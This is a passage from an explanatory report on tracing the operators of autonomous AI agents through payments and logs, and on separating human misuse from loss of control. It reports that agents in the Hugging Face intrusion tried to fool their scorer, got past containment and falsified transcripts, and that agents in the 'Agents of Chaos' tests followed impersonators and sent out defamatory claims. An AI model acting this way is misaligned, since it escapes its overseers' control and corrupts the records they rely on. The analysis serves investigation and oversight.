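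Police often try to identify the person behind a group of blockchain addresses by looking for a link to an exchange. *Argumentation Schemes for Blockchain Deanonymization* (2023) describes such a link as arguably the most important thing to learn about the addresses, because police can then ask the exchange for the customer's details.

How much an exchange knows about its customers depends on its identity checks. In *D'Aloia v Persons Unknown*, the deputy High Court judge Richard Farnhill (2024) describes the checks at Bitkub, a Thai exchange. A basic customer gave a name, address, date of birth and national identity card number. Bitkub checked the card against a government database but did not independently verify the rest. Customers who wanted to withdraw more than 2 million baht a day, roughly $60,000, also had to prove their address and income. An operator can open an email account under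 an invented name, but would find it much harder to pass a check like this with one.

The public trail normally ends at the exchange. Bitkub moved deposits into a pooled wallet and credited the customer's account, much as a bank does with cash. If Lena later withdraws money, it comes from the pool, and only the exchange's records connect it to her deposit.

### Bills for servers, models and domain names

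Agents without wallets still cost money to run. Nobody has reported a wallet belonging to MJ Rathbun, but somebody presumably paid the model providers it used. A model provider, a hosting company and a domain registrar can each have a billing name, payment details and a list of dates. If the customer paid by card, the bank that issued it has probably checked the customer's identity.

The bills for an agent's server and model access continue for as long as it runs, so an operator who conceals the first payment has to conceal the later ones too. If the same card paid for both, one person probably arranged both, even if the accounts are in different names. If the agent pays a hosting company from its own wallet, the ledger records the payment and the company can identify the account it credited.

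In *United States v. Sterlingov*, prosecutors used a payment for a domain name to link Roman Sterlingov to Bitcoin Fog, a mixing service like Tornado Cash but for bitcoin rather than coins on Ethereum. They said he had paid for the domain name in 2011 through a series of currency conversions, and they traced the money back to an exchange account in his own name. Sterlingov denied running the service and said he had only been a customer. A jury convicted him in 2024.

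Like a model account, a bill can point to the wrong person, for instance if the card was stolen.

### How investigators group addresses

One person can have hundreds of addresses, so investigators try to work out which ones have the same controller. The best-known method, common spending, works on Bitcoin. Suppose someone wants to pay 1 bitcoin but has 0.6 at address X and 0.5 at address Y. The wallet software combines them in one transaction, which needs the keys to both addresses, so an observer can infer that the same person controls X and Y. If a later transaction spends from both Y and Z, the observer can add Z to the group.

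Bitcoin's original white paper mentions this inference. Fergal Reid and Martin Harrigan used it in 2011 to investigate an alleged theft, and Sarah Meiklejohn and colleagues applied it on a large scale in 2013. Meiklejohn's team identified many of the groups by doing business with exchanges, shops and gambling sites and noting which addresses the money went to or came from. According to *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering* (2016), the method works well largely because people reuse addresses.

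The rule assumes that nobody combines funds with a stranger, but some people do so deliberately. In a CoinJoin, several people put their coins into a single transaction for privacy, and the rule wrongly treats them as one person. One such mistake can join two large, otherwise unrelated groups of addresses. *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (2019) warns that wrong groupings can lead to false convictions. *CoinJoin ecosystem insights for Wasabi 1.x, Wasabi 2.x and Whirlpool* (Svenda, Gavenda and colleagues, 2026) reports that CoinJoins with a central coordinator have mixed more than 391,000 bitcoins since 2018.

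A second Bitcoin rule concerns change. In the example above, 0.1 bitcoin is left over, and the software returns it to the payer, often at a new address. The rule adds that address to the payer's group. But Bitcoin doesn't mark which output is the change, so the observer has to guess from clues such as the amounts. If the observer guesses wrong, a shopkeeper's address ends up in his customer's group. *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) points out that researchers had little reliable data for testing such guesses.

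Common spending, which links addresses that fund the same payment, is of little use against many trading agents because an ordinary payment on Ethereum comes from a single address. Investigators there rely more on deposit addresses, which exchanges give to customers for receiving funds. If two addresses send money to the same customer's deposit address, that customer probably controls both. Friedhelm Victor, who proposed this rule for Ethereum in 2020, found it the most effective of the three he tested. It fails when a customer gives his deposit address to someone who owes him money, or when the exchange lets several customers share an address.

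Investigators also look at who first funded an address. Someone normally has to send a new Ethereum address some ether before it can pay transaction fees. If one address sent the first ether to five agents, the same person may well run all five. But an exchange's main wallet also funds thousands of unrelated customers, and a company that sets up wallets for other people's agents may fund all of them. A shared funder is therefore useful evidence only once the investigator knows what kind of address the money came from.

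Mixing services weaken all these methods. Transfers between blockchains also weaken them, because the investigator has to match a payment on one ledger with a separate payment on another. The match may rest only on similar amounts and times, which is much weaker evidence than a direct payment.

### How often the groupings are wrong

Researchers can measure tracing errors only if they know who really controlled the addresses. *Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) covers three criminal services for which this was known, a mixer and two dark-web markets that police had seized. It compares each service's true addresses with those that Chainalysis, the largest tracing company, attributed to it. Thomson Reuters gives the results for each service.

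| Seized service | Share of its addresses that Chainalysis found | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| BestMixer | 25% | 0.01% |
| Hansa Market | 79% | 0.15% |
| Wall Street Market | 95% | 0.11% |

Chainalysis rarely attributed an address to the wrong service, but it missed three quarters of BestMixer's addresses. If its software links an agent to a suspect, that is therefore much better evidence than the absence of a link, which does little to clear the suspect. Lubbertsen and colleagues also tested a second tracing company and concluded that the results were hard to generalise.

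Common spending looks less reliable by itself. Müller, Elsner and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Is the Multi-Input Heuristic for Bitcoin Address Clustering*, tested it against address lists that European cryptocurrency companies had to report by law. They measured precision, the share of the rule's groupings that are correct, and recall, the share of correct groupings that the rule finds.

When Müller and colleagues considered only the addresses on the lists, the rule never merged two companies and had a recall of 0.71, though one large company accounted for much of that result. When they counted every address in each group, including those on no list, precision was 0.36 and recall was 0.44. For some companies the rule failed almost completely. Some of the unlisted addresses may have belonged to the companies, which would make the true precision higher, but a prosecutor could hardly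 rely on that possibility.

These studies tested businesses with large numbers of addresses, so their error rates don't apply to an individual who runs one agent. A closer match is an earlier test from 2015, in which Jonas Nick used a flaw in a Bitcoin program to learn the contents of 37,585 users' wallets. *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* reports that common spending linked about 69% of the addresses. That figure doesn't measure how often the rule would add a stranger's address to a user's group.

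Software may also help catch bad merges. *Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) trains a neural network on the pattern of payments and uses it to split each group of addresses into smaller ones. If a group splits into two parts that have little in common, an investigator can check the transaction that joined them.

### Commercial tracing software in an American court

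Sterlingov's lawyers challenged the software as well as the conclusion. Prosecutors had used Reactor, a Chainalysis program, to attribute addresses to Bitcoin Fog. The defence called Reactor "junk science" and said it had no peer review or known error rate. The defence's expert, Jonelle Still of the rival company CipherTrace, called the attributions "unverifiable" and pointed out that no standards body oversees tracing companies, as Fortune (2024) reported.

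An American federal judge must decide whether expert evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear. Money Laundering News' *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024) lists the factors from the Supreme Court case *Daubert*: whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has passed peer review, its known or potential error rate, and whether the relevant scientists accept it. Norton Rose Fulbright's *When Blockchain Analytics Meet the Daubert Test* reports that official guidance on the rule calls for giving the judge an estimate of the error rate where possible.

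Judge Randolph Moss held several hearings and admitted the forensic evidence. He noted that someone with the public ledger and enough time could check the program's results for a particular group of addresses by hand. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the conviction on 25 September 2026 and found the evidence sufficiently reliable, as Keely (2026) reports in *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

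The decision lets juries hear this kind of evidence, but a defendant can still dispute a particular attribution. The studies by Lubbertsen, Müller and their colleagues appeared after Sterlingov's trial, so later defendants can cite error rates that he could not. Those rates will be most useful to someone whose link to a crime depends on a large group of addresses. Omar's trace relies on only a handful of payments, and Lena's lawyer could check them all in an afternoon.

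### Why the tracing in *D'Aloia* failed

Fabrizio D'Aloia lost about £2.5 million in cryptocurrency to a fake investment site. His expert, Robert Moore, traced some of it through 14 transfers to a customer's account at Bitkub. The account had received 400,000 units of tether, a dollar stablecoin, and Moore concluded that 46,291 of them were D'Aloia's. After a full trial, the judge, Farnhill, held that D'Aloia had not shown that any of his money had reached that account.

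The tracing was difficult mainly because the wallets along the way also held other people's money. One contained about 781,000 tether before it received 183,000 more, of which Moore attributed 96,022 to D'Aloia. The wallet then paid out 18,731 and 31,000, received more money from elsewhere, and sent 400,000 onwards.

Moore's report claimed to use "first in, first out", a rule from an 1816 banking case, which treats the oldest money in an account as the first to leave. Under that rule, about 731,000 of the original balance was still ahead of D'Aloia's money when the 400,000 left, so none of the 400,000 was his. Another method shares each outgoing payment among everyone whose money is in the wallet at the time, and would give him about 25,700. Moore seems to have subtracted the two smaller payments entirely from D'Aloia's share:

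96,022 − 31,000 − 18,731 = 46,291

Moore gave no good reason why both payments should have come out of D'Aloia's money. Days before the trial, D'Aloia's solicitors explained that Moore had ignored opening balances and other incoming payments and followed the largest payment out, which contradicted his report. He had also traced a much larger sum to the account with different software. When Bitkub's barrister asked him to justify the subtraction, he replied that his first aim was to identify the people involved.

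That is a sensible aim for an investigator, but D'Aloia was claiming particular money from Bitkub. In a fraud case, Farnhill would have accepted a method other than first in, first out, provided it was sound, properly evidenced and fair to the other victims.

The ruling is less discouraging for a victim who only wants to identify the person responsible. Farnhill accepted that the 400,000 came from whoever was behind the fraud, even though he could not say whose money it had been. The funds had moved through the wallets very quickly for no apparent honest reason, and he inferred that one person or group had directed nearly all the transfers.

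Bitkub's identity check also led to a real person, but she may not have been in charge. She had declared an income of under 30,000 baht a month, less than $1,000, yet she withdrew about 33 million baht in three days. Farnhill found that she was actively involved, either as one of the fraudsters or as a money mule, someone who lends her account to criminals, but he recognised that she might have handed control of the account to somebody else. If an agent's profits go to an account like hers, the investigator still has to find out who gave the account holder instructions.

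### Sending court papers to a wallet

A claimant must normally notify the defendant before a court will decide the case. If the defendant is known only by a wallet address, the claimant can send the court papers there. An earlier ruling in D'Aloia's case was the first reported decision to allow papers to be served by non-fungible token (NFT), a unique token on a blockchain (Wyatt and Whitehouse, 2024). The court also allowed him to serve the defendants by email, as Lewis Silkin notes. In the same year as that ruling, a New York court let the exchange LCX send hackers a token containing a link to its court papers. The link showed LCX's lawyers whether anyone had clicked on it.

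The ledger proves that the token reached the address, but not that a person saw it. Someone who checks his wallet every day will probably notice the token but may mistake it for the advertising that strangers often send to wallets. A program that holds its own key, as TEE_HEE did, might receive the papers without alerting anyone. When the wallet is an agent's, a judge would therefore have good reason to require a second method of service, such as a message to the email address linked to the agent's accounts.

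A defendant who never replies can lose by default. Farnhill was willing to find that the Bitkub account holder had been involved partly because she had been served as the court ordered and had not answered. If the papers reach only a program, the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that its operator has no answer to the claim.

### What the payments leave open

Somebody launched a token called RATHBUN as Shambaugh's story spread. The agent's operator could have staged the attack to drive up the token's price and then sold. Shambaugh raises this possibility on The Shamblog, though he suspects outsiders launched the token. A token named after an agent may have no connection to the agent's operator, since anyone who had read the story could have created this one without the agent's permission.

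A trace might help decide between these explanations. If the address that created the coin had also paid one of the agent's bills before the article appeared, that would suggest the operator was involved. If the address had no connection with the agent and had launched coins about other people in the news, it would be even more likely that outsiders created this one. Nobody appears to have published such a trace. Even if the operator did create the coin, they might have decided to profit from the attention only after the article had spread.

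Finding the tokens in the agent's wallet would prove even less, because a wallet's owner can't ordinarily refuse a payment. Strangers sent Truth Terminal several memecoins, possibly as marketing, according to Arkham's *Terminal Of Truths* (2024). A memecoin's creator can send some coins to a famous agent and advertise that the agent holds them. An investigator should therefore give more weight to payments out of a wallet than to payments into it, since only somebody with the key can send money from it.

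The person who supplied the money may not be the operator either. Marc Andreessen did not run Truth Terminal, but a trace of the bot's first funding would have led to him. A donor is worth questioning because they may know who asked for the money, but giving it does not by itself make them a suspect.

The key has similar limits. Every payment from Lena's agent carries a valid signature, but if she and a friend both have copies of the key, the signature doesn't show which of them used it. It also doesn't show whether a person used the key at all. The ledger would look the same whether Lena ordered the memecoin purchase, approved it when the agent asked, or was asleep while the agent bought the coin by itself. Omar would need her messages to the agent and the agent's logs to tell these cases apart.

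## Telling human misuse from loss of control

Even after tracing the money to Lena, Omar doesn't know why her agent posted the false claim about the memecoin. Lena may have told it to lie, or she may not have looked at its posts for weeks. A stranger may have sent it an instruction to lie. Lena may also have seen the post, tried to shut the agent down and failed.

A prosecutor needs to know whether Lena intended the fraud. A government measuring how often AI systems escape human control should count her case only if she tried to stop the agent and couldn't. Headlines that call any misbehaving agent "rogue" don't distinguish misuse from loss of control.

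### Direction, intention and the power to stop

Three questions distinguish human misuse from loss of control. Did a person order, approve or knowingly allow the act? Did the act go against what the operator wanted? Could anyone stop the agent, and did they try?

| Category | Who directed the act | What the operator wanted | Whether anyone could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The operator | The harm, or something he knew would cause it | Usually yes, but he didn't want to |
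| Hijacking | An outsider | Something else | Often yes, once the operator noticed |
| Neglect | Nobody | Something else | Yes, but the operator wasn't watching or didn't bother |
| Loss of control | Nobody | Something else | Not readily: the agent got past a control or kept going after someone tried to stop it |

An unwanted act that a careful operator quickly stops is an ordinary accident. Priya read her agent's log every evening and could switch it off, so it would have been an ordinary accident if a fault in the agent had caused it to insult somebody.

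A case can change category over time, so the tests have to apply to each act separately. Robert Morris meant his worm to enter other people's computers, which was misuse, but he didn't mean it to crash them, and his attempt to stop it came too late. Lena's case could go from neglect to misuse if she read the false post and then let the agent publish another.

These categories describe what happened and leave open who is to blame. Someone who releases an agent and destroys the only password can lose control of it and still be to blame. Control is also a matter of degree. Summer Yue lost control of her agent for a few minutes, until she reached her computer.

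The best evidence of what an operator wanted is material from before the act, such as the agent's instructions, the limits on its accounts and the operator's messages to it. Anything the operator writes afterwards may be an excuse. A real attempt to stop an agent normally leaves traces, such as a changed password, a cancelled access key or an email to the hosting company, so an operator who claims to have tried should be able to produce at least one.

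### When an outsider gives the orders

*Agents of Chaos* tested how easily outsiders can direct somebody else's agent. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make OpenClaw agents misbehave on private servers. Each agent had an owner, who had set it up and could change its permissions, but the agents also carried out most requests from other people that didn't look harmful. One agent gave an outsider a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him.

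In one test, a researcher impersonated an agent's owner and told the agent a made-up story about a man planning violence. The agent emailed the accusation to its contacts. The agent had a known owner, so recipients of the defamatory message could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the owner had ordered it. In another test, a researcher persuaded an agent to follow a set of rules that the researcher could keep editing. The agent later removed people from the server because the edited rules listed them as banned.

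An investigator therefore needs to see everything the agent read before the act, including the owner's instructions, strangers' messages and any document that other people could change. MJ Rathbun read GitHub comments and Moltbook posts, and either could have contained an instruction from an outsider, though nobody has reported finding one.

A dishonest operator could also falsely claim that an outsider hijacked the agent. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* resisted many attacks. One refused more than 14 variations on a request that claimed false authority, and another would not forge the sender of an email. An operator who blames an outsider should be able to point to the message that hijacked the agent. *Agents of Chaos* can't show how likely such a claim is to be true, because it looked for single examples and did not estimate how often attacks succeed.

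The agents in these tests rarely took the initiative. Even when their owners told them to act autonomously, they tended to ask for detailed instructions. Faulty scheduling software may explain some of this, but their passivity is still a modest reason to look for a person behind anything elaborate that an OpenClaw agent did in early 2026. That reason is weaker for Rathbun, whose operator had told it not to ask.

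### What the timing of posts can show

Outsiders usually can't see an agent's messages, but they can see when it posts. OpenClaw wakes an agent on a schedule. An agent running by itself might therefore post at fairly even intervals, while a person who prompts it at odd moments would make them uneven. In his study of Moltbook, Li measured this with the coefficient of variation (CoV), the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by their average:

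CoV = σ / μ

Suppose two agents each post six times. The gaps between posts are 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4 hours for the first agent, and 1, 1, 2, 1 and 15 hours for the second. Both average 4 hours, but the standard deviation is about 0.63 hours for the first and 5.5 hours for the second. Dividing each by the mean gives coefficients of variation (CoVs) of 0.16 and 1.38. Li treats a CoV below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy, one above 1 as a sign of human prompting, and values in between as ambiguous. Li would therefore class the first agent as autonomous and the second as human-influenced.

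Li's percentages refer to several different groups, which are easy to confuse.

| Figure | What it measures | Share of which group |
|---|---|---|
| 17.6% | Authors with at least five posts, the minimum for classification | All 55,932 authors |
| 15.3% | CoV below 0.5, autonomous-leaning | The 9,838 classifiable authors |
| 29.9% | CoV from 0.5 to 1, ambiguous | The 9,838 classifiable authors |
| 54.8% | CoV above 1, human-leaning | The 9,838 classifiable authors |
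| 87.7% | Irregular timing | Authors who posted within six hours of the site's reopening |
| 36.9% | Irregular timing | "Overall", with no group specified |

The human-leaning authors make up less than 10% of all authors in the data. Shambaugh's figure of 54% for humans posing as bots on Moltbook probably comes from this study, but he describes it as a share of activity. Li counted authors, and an author he classes as human-leaning can be a real agent that somebody prompts.

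Li tests the method mainly against a shutdown of Moltbook. A security breach took the site offline, for 44 hours by his account, and every agent needed new login credentials when it reopened on 3 February 2026. Li expected agents with closely involved owners to return first. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

This is weaker support than it looks. The 36.9% can't refer to the classifiable authors, since 54.8% of those were irregular. Elsewhere in the paper, Li contradicts his main claim by writing that the regular agents resumed posting before human operators returned. He also dates the start of the shutdown to 31 January, which would make it about 68 hours long. Because every agent needed new credentials, a quick return shows that an owner was paying attention, not that the owner told the agent what to post.

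The shutdown can also distort the measure. Suppose an agent's record has ten gaps of exactly 4 hours between posts, and the shutdown adds one of 48 hours. The average gap rises to 8 hours and the standard deviation to about 12.6 hours, so the CoV rises from 0 to about 1.6 and a perfectly regular agent is classified as human-influenced. Li describes removing gaps shorter than one second but mentions no correction for the shutdown. Many of the agents that came back in the first six hours would have had this long gap in their records, so it could account for some of the 87.7%.

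A larger study of Moltbook gives another reason not to assume that irregular timing means a human is in control. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days. Of the 100 most active agents that were still active near the end, 99 had irregular timing, with a coefficient of variation (CoV) of at least 0.7. But these agents were plainly automated. Their median gaps between actions were under four minutes, and the busiest took 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. They worked in rapid bursts separated by pauses, which produces a high CoV even without human intervention.

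The result from Zerhoudi and colleagues shows that irregular timing is not, by itself, evidence of a person. It doesn't prove Li's 54.8% wrong, though. Li looked only at posts, because agents answer comments at irregular times anyway, while Zerhoudi and colleagues chose the 100 busiest agents by posts and comments together. The busiest agents are also unlikely to be typical.

Regular timing isn't evidence of autonomy either, because someone can write an insult and have software post it every four hours. Li acknowledges that operators could schedule their prompts, and he had no set of posts of known origin.

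Moltbook also influenced what the agents did and when. Each agent regularly downloaded a checklist from the site and followed it. Zerhoudi and colleagues found six changes to the site's instructions during the 40 days they studied, and daily posts fell by half after one of them. Li found that the phrase "my human", which many readers took as a sign of emerging AI culture, appeared in the site's suggestions for what to post about. A website's suggestions can therefore lead an agent to write something its operator never asked for.

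Timing is more useful for showing that software posted the comments, or that several accounts have the same controller. Four accounts flooded Moltbook with comments, and when two or more of them replied to the same post, the median gap between their replies was 12 seconds. Li took this as a sign that one person's script was running the accounts, although the comments were more varied than he would have expected from a script. Even a firm link between the accounts would help only with attributing them to a controller. To find out who directed a particular post, an investigator needs the messages the agent received.

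### What internal records added after the Hugging Face intrusion

In the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, investigators were able to read the agents' messages. The company already had a log of more than 17,000 events from the intrusion, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. It used the log to reconstruct the timeline and work out which credentials the intruder had touched. It could tell that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but it did not know which model the system used. It reported the intrusion to the police without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

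The log contained only a hint of the motive. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, said the intruder had browsed cybersecurity datasets and ignored things a human attacker could sell. But a curious researcher or a foreign intelligence service might have done the same.

On 21 July OpenAI settled the attribution by announcing that the intruders were its own models, which it had been testing for hacking ability. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. But he was judging from outside OpenAI, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in the answer. Outsiders could not tell from either company's statement what the agents had been trying to do.

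OpenAI then let in two people from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' chains of thought. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes a chain of thought as text in which a model reasons about what it is trying to do and how.

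METR found that many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They looked for a way to fool the program that scored them, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face to do so. Tom's Hardware had reported that the models were looking for the answers, but METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked. The agents' reasoning also showed that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

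If the transcripts had contained an order from an OpenAI employee to attack Hugging Face, the incident would have been misuse, even though Hugging Face's log could have been identical. METR instead traced the attack to the agents' joint efforts to cheat. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the models' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The agents' own reasoning is better evidence for this than OpenAI's description, because the agents wrote it before anyone had a reason to excuse their actions.

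The transcripts are still imperfect evidence. The agents had looked for ways to alter them, and METR found that about 7% of those it evaluated contained false entries, all on a small scale. The investigators also relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable, and some of the agents' communication was missing from their data. A chain of thought can also leave out what led the model to act, so it helps to compare it with logs that the agent doesn't write. In *Agents of Chaos*, for example, an agent claimed to have deleted a secret, but its owner could still see the email in his mailbox.

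OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. METR wrote that, except where noted, the company had removed nothing important to its conclusions. A reader commenting on a copy of the report still objected to the "extremely restrictive terms" and called for the kind of access that American air-crash investigators get.

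It is harder to say whether anyone tried to stop the agents. They had got past controls that OpenAI built to isolate them. OpenAI could presumably have ended the test once its staff realised what was happening. METR's investigation did not cover how OpenAI investigated the incident, so its report gives little evidence of when that was.

METR has since urged independent investigations of such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants them to establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning changed, whether the agents deceived people and whether their training had encouraged the behaviour. For an agent like Rathbun, an investigator would need the conversation history on the operator's machine and the logs of several model providers. Either could contain the operator's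 short messages from the night of the article, if anyone has kept them.

### Three official definitions of loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by independent experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way for people to regain it. Hardly any of today's ownerless agents would meet this definition, because the model provider or the hosting company can usually cut them off.

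The European Union's voluntary code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models describes loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This definition is broader, because people might still be able to shut down a model they can no longer direct reliably.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, refers to loss of control without defining it. Developers must report loss of control to the state if it causes death or bodily injury. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. They need not report deception that occurs in a test designed to bring it out.

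| Definition | Whose control matters | Harm or severity required | Would the Hugging Face intrusion count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Anyone's | No clear way to regain control | Probably not, because the attack ended within days |
| EU code of practice | Humans' | None in the definition itself | Probably, because OpenAI could not reliably direct the agents |
| SB 53, reportable loss of control | Not stated | Death or bodily injury | No, because nobody has reported an injury |

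SB 53's rule on deception might still apply to the intrusion, because the agents tampered with their transcripts during a test of hacking, not deception. But they were trying to fool the scorer, and it is debatable whether that counts as getting around OpenAI's monitoring. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident "a major warning shot", but an official count based on injuries would leave it out.

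The definitions also disagree about cases where people give up control on purpose. During TEE_HEE's sealed week, nobody was supposed to be able to change what it did. The international report's definition would exclude it because its makers could still switch off the machine. The EU wording comes closer to including it, since people could no longer direct or modify the agent, but that wording refers to a model, and TEE_HEE's language model ran elsewhere under its provider's control. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", which doesn't describe TEE_HEE because its makers had locked themselves out.

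Neglect is also hard to classify. The 2025 edition of the international report distinguished active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines people's control, from passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. An operator who tells his agent not to ask him anything is a small example of passive loss of control. This report treats him as neglectful as long as he could still stop the agent by trying, because otherwise every inattentive operator would count as having lost control.

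All three texts were written with large AI companies in mind. SB 53 puts the duty to report on developers of frontier models, so a hobbyist who loses control of an agent isn't required to report it. The state might never find out unless the agent's model provider did.

### Forecasting questions and incident databases

Forecasting questions have to be precise because someone must eventually decide whether the answer was yes or no. One question on the forecasting site Metaculus is whether an event precipitated by AI malfunction will cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage by 2032. The word "malfunction" makes the operator's intentions decisive. If someone releases an agent to cause harm and it does, the agent has worked as intended, so the event would not naturally count.

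Another Metaculus question is whether a global catastrophe, if one happens before 2100, will be principally due to the deployment of some AI system. A deliberate release would count as deployment, whoever was behind it. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk used a similarly broad test, counting a catastrophe as caused by AI if it would have been extremely unlikely without AI's substantial involvement. Neither test requires knowing who operated the system, but a "yes" would not show whether the cause was misuse or loss of control.

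Suppose an agent that nobody claims shuts down a payment network and causes $2 billion in damage. The answer to the malfunction question would depend on what the unknown operator wanted, and the only evidence might be a file on the operator's laptop. Metaculus can annul a question or resolve it as ambiguous. If the question's author had instead made "no" the default without proof of a malfunction, some malfunctions of anonymously released agents would go uncounted, and malfunctions would look rarer than they are. Forecasters would count ordinary sabotage as a failure of AI if the default were "yes" for every unclaimed agent.

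A question about loss of control should therefore specify whether a deliberate release counts, how to answer if the operator is still unknown at the deadline, and whose evidence is sufficient. It could require, for instance, that an outside investigator with access to the agent's logs confirm that the agent kept going after someone tried to stop it. Such criteria would produce fewer positive answers, but each would be stronger evidence that control was lost.

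Incident databases mostly collect reports that other people have written. The AI Incident Database, for example, lists six reports on the Rathbun case, including The Shamblog's post about the operator's statement. An entry there is good evidence that somebody made an allegation, but it doesn't independently confirm what happened. The number of reports also depends on how much attention a case got.

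The database also uses categories from MIT's AI Risk Repository to record whether a human or an AI caused the harm and whether the outcome was intentional, with a third option for cases where the sources are unclear. Incident counts should keep these unclear cases separate, because incidents involving unclaimed agents will often be among them.

### One rule applied to four cases

The table at the end of this section applies the same rule to each case:

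1. Choose one act. Rely on evidence that someone other than the operator has checked, or on admissions that count against the operator.
2. If the operator directed the act, it is misuse if he asked for the harm or knowingly accepted it. If an outsider directed it, it is hijacking.
3. If nobody directed the act and the operator didn't want it, it is loss of control if the agent got past a control meant to prevent such acts, or kept going after someone tried to stop it. Otherwise it is neglect if the operator failed to take reasonable care, and an accident if he took it.
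4. If the evidence leaves a necessary step open, the case is unresolved.

ChaosGPT is easy to classify even though its maker is anonymous, because the maker's video shows the agent's instructions. The maker may have been joking, but the rule depends on what the agent was told to do.

Andy Ayrey approved Truth Terminal's endorsement of GOAT, so he directed it. That rules out loss of control, but it doesn't show that he knowingly accepted harm to GOAT's buyers.

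The Rathbun case needs two rows. For the night of the article, we have only the operator's account of what they told the agent, and Shambaugh's 75% estimate that the agent acted autonomously is too uncertain to settle the question. The six days afterwards are clearer, because the operator admits hearing about the angry reaction but let the agent carry on. That is at least neglect, and it would be misuse if the operator had also read the article and understood the harm it was doing.

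Under the rule, the Hugging Face intrusion counts as loss of control because the agents got past controls meant to contain them. The loss was temporary, and OpenAI may still have been careless in how it set up the test.

| Case and act | Did a person direct it? | Did the operator want it? | Could anyone stop it, and did they try? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosGPT: threatening tweets, April 2023 | Yes, its maker set the goal and waived approval | Yes, judging by the instructions | The maker could have stopped it and chose not to | Misuse, with almost no effect |
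| Truth Terminal: endorsing GOAT, October 2024 | Yes, Ayrey approved the tweet | Yes | Ayrey could have withheld the tweet | Not loss of control; misuse unresolved |
| MJ Rathbun: publishing the article, February 2026 | Unknown | The operator denies it | The operator could have, but may not have been watching | Unresolved |
| MJ Rathbun: six more days online | The operator knew of the reaction and let the agent continue | Unclear | The operator could have, but didn't try | At least neglect |
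| Hugging Face: the intrusion, July 2026 | No, according to METR's findings | No | The agents got past OpenAI's controls; it is unclear when staff first tried to stop them | Temporary loss of control |

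## What can be done when no responsible person is found

Suppose an agent gets into the computers of Nadia's seed company and deletes records that cost her $200,000 to rebuild. The agent ran a downloaded model, so no model provider has a log of its calls. The customer who rented its server gave a false name and paid from the agent's own wallet. The first money in that wallet came through a mixing service. The wallet still holds $50,000 in a stablecoin.

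Nadia wants somebody to stop the agent before it attacks another company, and she wants her money back. Getting the money back is harder, because a negligence claim needs a defendant. Several writers have proposed ways to provide a defendant or to compensate her without one.

### Cutting the agent off

Companies that know nothing about the releaser can still stop most agents, at least for a while.

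| Who acts | What it can cut off | How the agent might carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting company | The machine and the files on it | A copy on another server |
| Model provider | The account that makes the agent's calls | Another provider, or a downloaded model |
| Platform | The agent's accounts and posts | A new account |
| Exchange | Conversion of its cryptocurrency into cash | Payments directly from its wallet |
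| Stablecoin issuer | The coins, if the issuer kept the power to freeze them | Bitcoin or ether in its own wallet |

Leibo and colleagues propose a way to coordinate these refusals. Agents would have to register before they could do business, and a court could cancel the registration of an agent that caused harm. Model providers would check each agent against a list of agents under sanction before responding to its requests. They think this is feasible because the most capable models are expensive to train and come from a few identifiable companies.

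Nobody can stop Nadia's agent by recalling its model, because people have already downloaded copies. If the agent runs on its releaser's own computer, there is no hosting company to shut it down either. The internet provider could disconnect the agent, but somebody would first have to work out which connection it was using.

Whoever has the machine can stop an agent by unplugging it, even if the agent runs in a trusted execution environment. TEE_HEE's makers could have done this. But if the only copy of the wallet's key is inside, unplugging the machine may put the $50,000 out of everyone's reach, so an investigator should try to secure the money before unplugging the machine. Nadia is lucky that the money is in a stablecoin, because some issuers can freeze their coins and issue replacements to a victim without the key, which nobody can do with ether.

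A stopped agent can also come back by copying itself and getting new credentials. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a "phoenix company", which a failed firm's owners set up to continue the business without its debts. They suggest putting new agents from a sanctioned operator on probation, and making identities impossible to sell or give away.

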